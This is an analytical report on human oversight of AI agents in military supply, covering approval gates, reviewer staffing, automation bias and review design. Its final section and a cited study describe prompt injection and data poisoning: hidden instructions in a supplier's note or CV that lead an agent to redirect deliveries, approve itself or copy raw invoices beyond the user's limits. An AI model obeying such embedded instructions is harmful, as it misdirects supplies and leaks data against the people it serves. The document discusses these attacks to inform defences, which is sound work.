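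Scale AI's brief on military doctrine proposes three levels of authority for agents, "advise, recommend, orchestrate", which doctrine would assign by function, level of command and consequence. The brief doesn't define the levels. The first two probably match advice and an approval gate, but "orchestrate" could mean acting within limits, acting under supervision by exception, or coordinating other agents and then waiting for approval. An officer ordered to let an agent "orchestrate" fuel deliveries would not know whether a tanker could leave without her approval.

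The company also has a financial interest in where the human is placed. It has a multimillion-dollar contract in Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for AI-assisted planning, according to Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*. The company's idea of grading authority by consequence is still sensible, and security agencies with no commercial stake recommend something similar.

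Australian government bodies differ in the kind of human oversight they emphasise. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* describes one example of suitable oversight, in which systems run on their own while people observe and intervene when needed. After the gym-booking incident, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended having a person review and approve what agents do. The two approaches are compatible if agencies reserve the looser one for reversible actions, but departments that each read only one of them could build very different systems.

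### Twenty years of standing limits

The Defense Logistics Agency has used standing limits since long before AI agents existed. In May 2004 it introduced a rule-based purchasing program called PACE. For purchases of up to $100,000, the program requested prices from suppliers, chose a supplier and issued the contract. If a price looked unreasonable or the program could not choose, it passed the case to a human buyer. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012) quotes an agency guide as saying that a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer". From fiscal year 2008 to 2010, the program issued 333,304 contracts this way, 62 per cent of its total, worth more than $1.5 billion.

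The auditors and the agency disagreed about whether anyone had decided on these purchases. The program put a contracting officer's electronic signature on each contract without telling the officer before or afterwards. The auditors concluded that this broke the law, because a person cannot intend to sign a document she has never seen. The agency replied that its officers had agreed to let the program sign for them, and that the law allows such "electronic agents". It argued that an officer needed to know only the program's rules for handling orders. The Pentagon's lawyers sided with the agency.

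The agency's argument is reasonable for a program with fixed rules but, as with the overnight alternator order, much weaker for a language model.

The audit also shows a problem with limits based on price, which is a poor guide to urgency. PACE sorted purchases largely by price. The agency sent its most urgent requests to emergency buyers, but it left many in the next two priority classes to PACE because it feared having too few buyers. Those orders took an average of 23 days to reach a contract and about 76 days to arrive. One request, for 40 medical headlamps costing $1,389 in all, waited 84 days for a contract.

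Reviews after purchase missed much of the program's work. One supply centre picked its review sample mainly by dollar value, and its September 2010 sample contained none of the program's contracts. At another, reviewers examined 671 purchases, of which 27 had come through the program. During the audit, the agency ordered its centres to include representative samples.

The Defense Logistics Agency still automates some purchases. According to its *Master Solicitation for Automated Simplified Acquisitions* (2026), the automated program considers only quotes that match the request exactly, and compares them on price alone. People handle any purchase that requires a test of the first items produced. Under *Part 13* of the agency's purchasing directive, senior officials must approve exclusions from the automated process, and staff record a reason for each excluded item or request.

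A quote is also ineligible for an automated award if the supplier types anything in the remarks field. The rule is crude, since a remark may say only that the goods will come in two boxes, but it has the advantage that the software never has to interpret remarks. A language model could read them and pass the harmless ones, so that fewer orders needed a person. The dollar limit would stay the same, but the agent would be making a judgement that a buyer makes now.

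### Who decides what reaches the gate

Every arrangement except advice alone needs a rule for sorting actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple rule in which the software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on an approved list, and sends everything else to a person. An army might forbid any draw on its war reserve of fuel and allow up to 10,000 litres per battalion per week from ordinary stock. A request that nobody foresaw, such as fuel for an ally, would match neither rule and so go to the supply officer. Supervision by exception instead lets unforeseen requests through unless something marks them as unusual.

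The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also suggest separating an agent that reads data from one that acts, so that an error in the first, or an attack on it, cannot directly send a tanker. Having people set the approval rules partly answers Davidovic's objection that an agent has to interpret when to consult a human. An agent can apply a limit of 10,000 litres without interpretation, but it would still have to interpret a rule that requires approval for "unusual" actions.

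People don't fully agree on what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Supply officers might agree more closely about orders measured in litres and trucks, but an army should have several officers sort the same sample of orders by risk before it writes the rules.

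### A design for the Brazilian armed forces

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, September 2026) combines several of these ideas in the design of a system for Brazil's navy, army and air force. The design comes from the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, a Brazilian engineering school, and nobody has built or tested it.

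A staff officer would send a request to a coordinating agent, which would split it among specialised agents, each limited to the data and tools its role required. For a resupply request, one agent might look up fuel stocks while another compared routes using maps, weather forecasts and reports of dangerous areas. The coordinating agent would then return a recommendation with its supporting evidence. A human would have to approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems.

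The agents' permissions would depend on the level at which someone was using them:

| Level of use | What the agent could read | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive data such as logistics, finance and maintenance records | Search more freely, but only write reports and analyses |
| Strategic | Combined intelligence and high-level plans | Write analyses and scenarios |
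| Operational | Command data for a whole theatre | Propose courses of action for the commander's approval |
| Tactical | Sensor data from one unit or platform, possibly live | Raise alerts and make suggestions |

The battalion's fuel request involves data from two of these levels, since its stock figures are administrative but the road move is in an operational plan. An agent with only administrative data would miss the move, as the scripted bot did, and report no problem. The coordinating agent could avoid this by combining the two sets of data, but it would then have a fairly good picture of where the battalion was going, which would be useful to an enemy. Logistics data are also more sensitive than the administrative level implies, since a build-up of fuel can reveal an attack.

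Braga and colleagues propose testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure how much sooner commanders received options, how well these matched the ones experts had defined, what share of recommendations came with complete evidence, and how well the system resisted attacks. They would also record how often people reject or change a recommendation (the override rate) and how long they take to approve one.

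They class these last two measures, override rate and approval time, as the cost of human oversight, which could mislead. A force that treated overrides purely as a cost would reward its officers for agreeing with the agent. An override rate of 1 per cent or an approval time of five seconds may mean that the agent is nearly always right or that officers have stopped reading its output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tracking both figures together with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, to help distinguish the two explanations.

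### What the approver needs to see

A gate gives the officer a real choice only if it shows her enough to disagree. A prompt that reads "Approve order 4471: 10,000 L, 06:00 Wed?" gives her almost nothing to judge. A better screen for the same tanker would show:

- the sources, with the 30,000 litres linked to the battalion's evening report and the 14,000 to the movement plan
- the options the agent rejected, such as bringing the convoy forward (no escort until Thursday afternoon) or borrowing from the next battalion (also moving)
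- the uncertainty, which is that the fuel will last until the convoy arrives if the move burns only 12,000 litres, but will run out at 04:00 on Thursday if it burns 18,000
- the consequences, which are about five hours without fuel if she refuses, and one of the division's six tankers away for most of Wednesday if she approves
- how to stop the delivery, by cancelling before 06:00 on Wednesday or calling the driver back before he unloads.

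The rejected options may be the most valuable information for the officer. If she knows that another unit can lend an escort on Thursday morning, she can bring the convoy forward and keep the tanker.

Software designers often leave the consequences of an action out of the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt displayed a computer command instead of what the command would do to the files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts in a session. A supply officer who sees only stock numbers and form codes is in much the same position as those users and has the same temptation to let actions through automatically.

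The officer reviewing an agent's proposal should be able to change it, as well as accept or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of check on Amazon's agent platform. In one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, the software hands control to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. The second suits supply better, because an officer will often agree that a battalion needs fuel but disagree about how much.

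The system should log what the screen displayed, who approved the order and when, and what the approver changed. Without a record of the display, an investigator could not tell whether the approver ignored a warning or never received one. The agent must not be able to edit this log. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

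An officer reviewing an agent's orders should be able to stop more than the one on her screen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers be able to pause a whole workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools and reverse pending actions. If the officer finds that the agent has misread gallons as litres for one battalion, she will want to hold every fuel order it has drafted that night.

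### The staffing sum

Reading a screen like this takes longer than clicking a button. Suppose that a headquarters' agents produce 600 recommendations a day and that a reviewer needs four minutes for each:

600 × 4 minutes = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours

That is a full day's work for five reviewers working eight hours each, with no breaks or phone calls. It also assumes that the work arrives evenly. If 200 recommendations arrive together after the evening status reports, the five reviewers need 2 hours and 40 minutes to clear them, and an urgent order at the back of the queue has to wait.

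The headquarters could instead sort the recommendations first. Reviewers would spend 15 minutes on each of the 60 with the most serious consequences, and check a random 5 per cent of the other 540:

- 60 × 15 minutes = 900 minutes, or 15 hours
- 27 × 4 minutes = 108 minutes, or 1.8 hours

The total is about 17 hours, slightly more than two reviewers can do in a day. This scheme also gives the 60 serious cases nearly four times as much attention as before.

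The headquarters gives up human review of 513 of the 540 routine recommendations each day. If 2 per cent of the 540 are wrong, there are about 11 errors a day, and even a perfect reviewer would find only about one every two days in the sample. The rest would go through. How many of them the full check would have caught depends on how well people review.

The sample is useful mainly for measuring the error rate, and it works slowly. After 20 days the reviewers would have checked 540 routine items and found about 11 errors, enough to estimate the true rate at roughly 1 to 3 per cent. If a software update introduced a new fault that caused one bad order a day, it would take two weeks for the sample to have a better than even chance of including one.

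The scheme also depends on sorting orders correctly. A serious order wrongly sorted as routine has a 95 per cent chance of going out without a person seeing it. So does each part of a large shipment that an agent has split into small ones, unless the limits apply to the total.

The saving could disappear in a war. Suppose the number of recommendations doubles to 1,200 and a quarter of them now have serious consequences. Reviewing those 300 for 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, and checking the 5 per cent sample of the rest takes 3 more. That needs ten reviewers, the same number as checking all 1,200 for four minutes each. A headquarters that had cut its staff to fit the peacetime figure would have to lower its review standards when mistakes do the most harm.

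Another remedy is to slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows too long. Two reviewers who spend four minutes on each recommendation can review 240 a day between them, so the agents could be limited to that number. The paper also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

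The Defense Logistics Agency's figures show why full review is unattractive on a large scale. *DLA's Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades* (Perry, 2025) reports that a team of 30 oversaw about 151,000 automated contract awards, worth $1.086 billion, in the year to May 2024. The agency estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken more than 400 additional specialists. That implies no more than about 380 purchases per specialist per year, or one and a half per working day. This rate is plausible for handling a whole purchase, but checking a finished proposal is much faster. An agency therefore has several staffing options between 30 people and 430.

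The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLA Fiscal 2025 Annual Report* states that 94 per cent of the agency's 3.9 million orders were automated. Most were delivery orders, which draw on existing contracts, so much of the human judgement came earlier, when officials agreed the terms.

Civilian agencies face the same shortage of reviewers. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes him as saying, "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted agents to do the work and then report back, which is close to supervision by exception.

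Rojas's conditions were that agents have minimal privileges and that the agency have a good risk framework, a well-protected network and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. Rojas gave no figures for his department's workload, so his remark reflects one official's view of the constraint and doesn't show that review is impossible. His conditions are mostly about security. They would help keep an intruder out of a fuel-ordering system, but a well-protected agent can still send a battalion the wrong amount of fuel.

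## Does human approval catch the agent's mistakes?

An officer who reviews an agent's fuel orders can mistakenly approve a bad order or reject a good one.

Approving an agent's recommendations too easily is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer makes an error of commission when she acts on bad advice, for example by sending a tanker to the wrong battalion because the agent named it. She makes an error of omission when she does nothing about a shortage because the software raised no alarm, although she would have noticed it on her own. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine has the better record. An officer whose reliance is well calibrated trusts the agent about as much as its record deserves, and more on the tasks it does well.

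Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died. An established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings contributed to the accidents. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error, the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to that paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

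### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults respond to advice on a military task. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, from nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. They had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. A "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an answer that the researchers had made right or wrong at random. The participant could keep the first answer or change it.

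People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a modest background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance. Still, a one-hour AI course may give supply officers just enough knowledge to make them rely on the agent more.

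In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that it does. The surveys were three years apart, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did were much better at recognising the aircraft in practice (77 per cent correct, compared with 52 per cent).

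The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description barely affected the civilians. An army would want its officers to respond like the cadets, provided the description is true. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, which was random. A vendor's false claim about testing might therefore do more harm with well-trained officers than with careless ones.

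Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted bad advice. That count looks doubtful. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, and reports 516 for the cadets. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice. That makes about 524 rounds with any AI advice, and random advice should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those. Many of the rejections may have come from people who were already right and had no reason to switch. The experiment is therefore much better evidence on automation bias than on algorithm aversion.

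### Planners who adjust forecasts

The closest evidence from logistics is older and comes from companies, where planners have corrected software's demand forecasts for decades. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. On average, the companies changed 75 per cent of their forecasts. At the three that were not retailers, the changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. That is a modest improvement for the effort involved, since one of the companies held 17 review meetings a month.

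Large changes tended to help, while small ones mostly wasted time. Downward changes did much better than upward ones. At the same three companies, more than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, and in those cases the planners would have done better to leave the forecast alone. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the planners could only have lowered forecasts, the improvement would have been over 20 points. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis, found that small changes often made forecasts worse.

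Fildes and Goodwin explain the finding on size by arguing that planners usually have a good reason for a large change, because they will have to justify it if it goes wrong. They attribute the finding on direction to optimism about sales. The first finding probably carries over to armies, but the second may not, because a military planner who rounds up is more likely to be afraid of running out than hopeful about demand.

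At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. The planners seemed to do terribly because they were adding safety stock to the forecast and still calling the result a forecast. The same confusion of forecast and requirement makes military stock figures hard to read.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the items. There was little sign that planners were using relevant information that the software lacked, which is the usual argument for letting them make changes.

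### Managers who override orders

An agent that needs human approval usually proposes a supply order, and a forecast is only an input to that order. Field experiments on orders have produced seemingly contradictory results. At a retailer of replacement car parts, managers who could override a data-driven tool's orders reduced profit by 5.77 per cent, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. They raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, presumably because the tool had little sales history to work with, but lowered it on mature and declining products.

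*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports another experiment, in which managers at a spare-parts chain could change the forecast that went into the ordering algorithm. This raised profit by 4.92 per cent compared with leaving the algorithm alone.

These were separate experiments, so the difference may have other causes, but it makes sense. A manager may have information about future demand that the software lacks, but she is less likely to be better at weighing the cost of storage against the cost of running out. So a supply officer who knows that 40 more trucks are coming should enter the trucks and let the formula calculate how many alternators to order, instead of typing in a bigger order.

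Some overrides are predictably bad. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines orders for fresh food at a European supermarket chain. Staff lowered the software's proposed order about 15 per cent of the time, rising to about 21 per cent when the item had recently run out. Those cuts made another shortage more likely. Staff probably made them because they treated sales as demand and forgot the customers who had found an empty shelf.

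A fuel report can mislead in the same way. A battalion that usually burns 9,000 litres a day but runs out at noon might report using 5,000, and an officer who takes that figure as its need will cut the next delivery. In simulations for the supermarket, blocking cuts after a shortage reduced new shortages and added little to the cost of stock. An army could have its software flag such a cut before accepting it.

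### Is the pair better than either one alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed people alone when they were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better.

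Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure comes from a much smaller set of 171 comparisons, because few experiments measure the AI by itself.

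A headquarters could easily make the same omission. If it only compares officers who have an agent with officers who don't, it will probably see an improvement, even if the officers are making some of the agent's proposals worse. To detect this, it also has to score the agent's original proposals.

Results were better where people and AI divided the work than where both did the same task. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the spare-parts experiment, in which people supplied information and the algorithm set the order.

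### Reviewing what an agent asks to do

Approving an agent's next action differs from judging a forecast because the problem may lie several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request itself is suspicious.

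They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 such requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
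| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

With the ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved more than half of the harmful requests. They approved fewer when given more information, which accounted for most of the improvement. Stating the consequence as well may have reduced approvals further, but that gain is statistically uncertain. There was no further gain when the harm depended on several earlier steps, as volunteers approved 7 in 30 of those requests with both of the fuller screens.

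Setting rules in advance did not prevent bad approvals in a similar experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

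The rule-writers let through about 60 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with about 40 per cent for people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, so fewer prompts alone did not make them careful. A standing limit of 10,000 litres is firmer than "ask", but anything above it still goes to a person, who may simply approve it.

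An agent's plan can be fluent and convincing but wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested agents on everyday tasks and found that users who helped with the planning fixed some flawed plans but made some good ones worse. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that people trust a plan more after the model revises it, without getting better at judging whether it is correct. An officer who sends a plan back should therefore check the revised version as carefully as the first.

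### The error sum

A headquarters can work out whether review is worth having. Take the 600 daily recommendations from the staffing example, and suppose that 5 per cent of them are wrong. Without review, 30 bad recommendations go through. Now suppose that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the bad ones but wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the good ones:

- Bad recommendations missed: 30 × 0.40 = 12
- Good recommendations overturned: 570 × 0.03 = about 17

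That leaves 29 errors, against 30 without review. At four minutes each, the reviewers have spent 40 hours to prevent one error. The general formula is:

Remaining errors = N × [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f]

Here N is the number of recommendations, p the share that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and f the share of good ones that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if c ÷ f is greater than (1 − p) ÷ p. With 5 per cent wrong, the second ratio is 19, so reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one. In this example they are 20 times as likely, so review reduces errors only slightly.

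| Change | Bad ones missed | Good ones overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Review as above | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Reviewers catch 80% instead of 60% | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Reviewers overturn 1% instead of 3% | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Reviewers see only the 60 most doubtful, with more time for each | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Overloaded reviewers catch 30% | 21 | 17 | 38 |

The largest gain comes from overturning fewer good recommendations, because there are 19 good ones for every bad one. A second officer could help by rechecking the recommendations that reviewers overturn. The reviewers in the example overturn about 35 a day, roughly half of them good, and rechecking them all would take less than two and a half hours.

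Reducing the workload to 60 recommendations does nearly as well, and at 15 minutes each, the review takes 15 hours instead of 40. But this result assumes that warning signs such as an old stock count identify half of the bad recommendations, and that the extra time lets reviewers catch 80 per cent of those. If the 60 included only a proportional share of the bad recommendations, the total would return to 29.

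However, counting errors equally can mislead, because some do more harm than others. Rejecting a correct order for alternators may delay them by a day, while approving an order that sends a garrison's winter fuel to the wrong place does far more harm. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a needless rejection, the review in the example cuts the total harm by more than half, from 300 units to 137. Raising the catch rate then becomes the better way to improve the review.

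Human review also becomes less useful as agents improve. If only 1 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers perform as before, review raises the number of errors from 6 to 20. Vaccaro and her colleagues likewise found in experiments that people tend to make the result worse once the AI is better than they are. A review step that helps this year may therefore do harm next year, unless someone keeps measuring both rates.

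Hossain and colleagues measured rates that can be used in the formula. With their best screen, volunteers caught 76 per cent of the harmful requests but rejected 14 per cent of the good ones. At those rates, the headquarters would have 88 errors a day. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer good orders, because half of the requests in the study were harmful and the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. But people who expect few errors also tend to catch a smaller share of them.

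### When an approval is not a decision

Suppose a duty officer approves 200 orders in a night. She has 20 seconds for each, sees only its number and quantity, and knows that her commander questions every refusal, so she arguably did not decide any of them.

Deciding means settling a question for reasons. To decide whether to approve an agent's order, a person needs time to consider the reasons, information that could count against the order, and the freedom to act on that information. If any of these is missing, she would approve a bad order as readily as a good one, and an investigator can't learn anything about the order from her approval.

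Commanders often sign papers they haven't read because they trust the staff who wrote them, and most people would still call that making a decision. A duty officer with good reason to trust an agent could make decisions the same way.

But in that case the officer made one decision, to trust the agent, and her 200 clicks added nothing to it. Replacing them with a standing limit would be more honest, and would let her spend her 67 minutes on the few orders that most need a person.

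The experiments support the conditions about both time and information, but the evidence for information is stronger. Volunteers in Hossain's study approved less than half as many harmful requests with the fullest screen as with the ordinary prompt. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a worse view of the aircraft, so time was only part of the cause. Neither experiment penalised refusals. A real supply officer would have to explain a refusal, and so may well approve more than these volunteers did.

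### Making review work

The most direct military evidence is for training and comes from the West Point comparison, though no one has proven that training caused the difference. A useful course would probably have officers work through the mistakes of the specific agent they will supervise, such as the time it read gallons as litres.

The officer can also make her own estimate before she sees the agent's. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

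If the officer in the earlier ammunition example writes down "eight trucks" before the agent proposes five, she has a reason to look for the cause of the difference, and may find that the stock count is a day old. If she sees the agent's figure first, she is more likely to find it reasonable. If nobody can explain the difference, averaging the two figures may be better than picking one. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1990 study of five companies in which combining forecasts from experts and a model improved accuracy.

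Making a separate estimate for every order would use up much of the time the agent saves, so it is most practical for the few orders with serious consequences and a random sample of the rest.

Nobody knows what share of the agent's mistakes reviewers catch, but a headquarters could estimate it by planting errors, also called seeded errors, in the queue. Airports have long inserted images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security screeners examine, partly because people who rarely see a target become worse at spotting one. A headquarters could add ten wrong orders a day, and the software would remove them after review so that none could go out. After 20 days it would have 200 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60 per cent to within about 7 percentage points. Planted errors may not keep reviewers of supply orders alert as they do airport screeners, so the headquarters would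 have to test that. It should also plant some unusual but correct orders, since the total number of errors depends heavily on how many of these the reviewers reject.

There is less evidence for protected time, meaning hours when a reviewer has no other duties. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast meetings make more changes early, then tire and accept later items with little scrutiny. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that oversight of agents varied with time pressure and warned that repeated approval may reflect fatigue more than preference.

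A better screen may add only modest review time. The volunteers in Hossain's study took 17 seconds longer per request with the fullest screen than with the ordinary prompt, or just under three hours more over 600 requests. A real resupply order would take longer to check, but the study shows that layout matters as well as time, because the volunteers were faster with the consequence summary than with the log and did at least as well. Since reviewers tire, they should check the most serious orders first.

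Recording the reason for every override takes little effort. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 per cent of companies claimed to do this, but none of the companies they observed did it effectively. With these records, an army could learn which kinds of override improve its plans and correct for the rest. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that statistically correcting for planners' habitual biases improved the forecasts the planners had adjusted.

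### Losing the skill to check

All these measures depend on the reviewer being able to make the plan herself. An officer who joins a headquarters after the agent arrives may never have built a resupply plan by hand, and she can't easily learn to spot errors by approving sound plans.

Research on forecasting suggests that an approver who lacks experience with the products would be worse at catching an agent's mistakes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a 1992 comparison of experienced warehouse planners with students and a statistical method, in which only knowledge of the products led to significantly better forecasts. In a series of studies at a British healthcare company, managers were good at picking out the inaccurate forecasts to revise, which is what an approver has to do. People get this kind of knowledge from handling the goods and seeing their own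 plans go wrong, and agents can reduce how often they do either.

How fast reviewers lose the skill is less clear. Vaccaro and her colleagues note that their 2026 analysis does not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. The agents may also make reviewing harder as reviewers' skills fade. Richard and colleagues argue that opaque agents that adapt and delegate to one another reduce an operator's understanding of the system, leave less time to intervene and make supervision more work.

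An army could help its staff maintain their planning skills by having them plan without the agent on randomly chosen days. This would slow planning somewhat, but it would also show how well the staff can still plan. If these plans get worse from year to year, the headquarters should assume that its reviewers are also missing more of the agent's mistakes.

Pressure to cut staff works against all of these remedies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI decision support to let the armed forces run processes such as ammunition resupply with less manpower "while maintaining quality and human judgement". That is possible if the savings come from collecting figures and writing orders, but much less likely if they come from checking the result.

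If a headquarters with 600 recommendations a day cuts its reviewers from five to two, each recommendation gets 96 seconds of review instead of four minutes. If the reviewers then catch 40 per cent of the agent's errors instead of 60, total errors rise from 29 to 35, which is more than with no review. The next budget will include the savings from three salaries, but the extra errors may go unreported because the record will show that a person approved every order.

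## Deception, lost communications and the limits of testing

Reviewers of an agent's orders mostly look for accidental errors, such as gallons misread as litres. An enemy can cause errors deliberately and make the resulting orders look ordinary. It can also jam the network so that orders never reach the people who normally approve them.

### Honest errors, false data and hidden instructions

Suppose a supplier sends a notice that 40 truck alternators will arrive on Friday, and an agent uses it to update the supply plan. An honest error, a deliberately false figure or a hidden instruction in the notice could mislead the agent.

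| Problem | What is in the notice | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A clerk typed 400 instead of 40 | Plans with 360 alternators that don't exist |
| False figure | An intruder in the supplier's system changed 40 to 400 | Makes the same mistake, at a time that suits the intruder |
| Hidden instruction | The figure is right, but a line in white text tells any AI reader to change the delivery address on other orders | May send other units' parts to the wrong place |

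A figure that an intruder has falsified is harder to catch than a typing error, because the intruder can change the invoice and packing list to match. Falsifying the figure is a form of data poisoning, while hiding an instruction in text that an AI agent reads is called prompt injection. Official guidance mostly uses "data poisoning" for corrupting a model's training data, but NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other American and allied agencies, also covers malicious changes to the data that a working system reads.

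A forecasting program keeps adjusting to the records it reads, so one false record can distort its forecasts for months. In the earlier alternator example, the corrected forecast was 0.98 alternators a month. If someone enters a false demand for 40 alternators three months after the last real one, the forecast jumps to about 3.1. A year later, after four genuine orders for three alternators each, it is still about twice as high as it should be.

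The NSA suggests that slow changes in the data or results probably mean conditions have shifted since training, while sudden and dramatic changes more likely mean an attack. This is a weak guide for military supply. One of the agency's own examples of ordinary change, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would be sudden. Fuel use also jumps on the first day of a war, and an enemy could falsify stock figures slowly, by 1 per cent a week. A sudden change is a good reason to phone the unit, but it doesn't show who caused it.

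Prompt injection works because language models do not firmly separate instructions from data. A model receives the developer's instructions and the supplier's notice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, using the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

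Databases have a similar weakness, but engineers can fix it by making the database treat whatever a user types as data. David C thinks language models may never get an equally complete fix. Filters that block known phrases are unreliable because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways.

Supply agents are especially exposed to manipulation because much of their job is reading messages from outsiders. This is an argument for the Defense Logistics Agency's crude rule against remarks on automated quotes, since any bidder could send instructions to a language model that screened the remarks.

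### Defences

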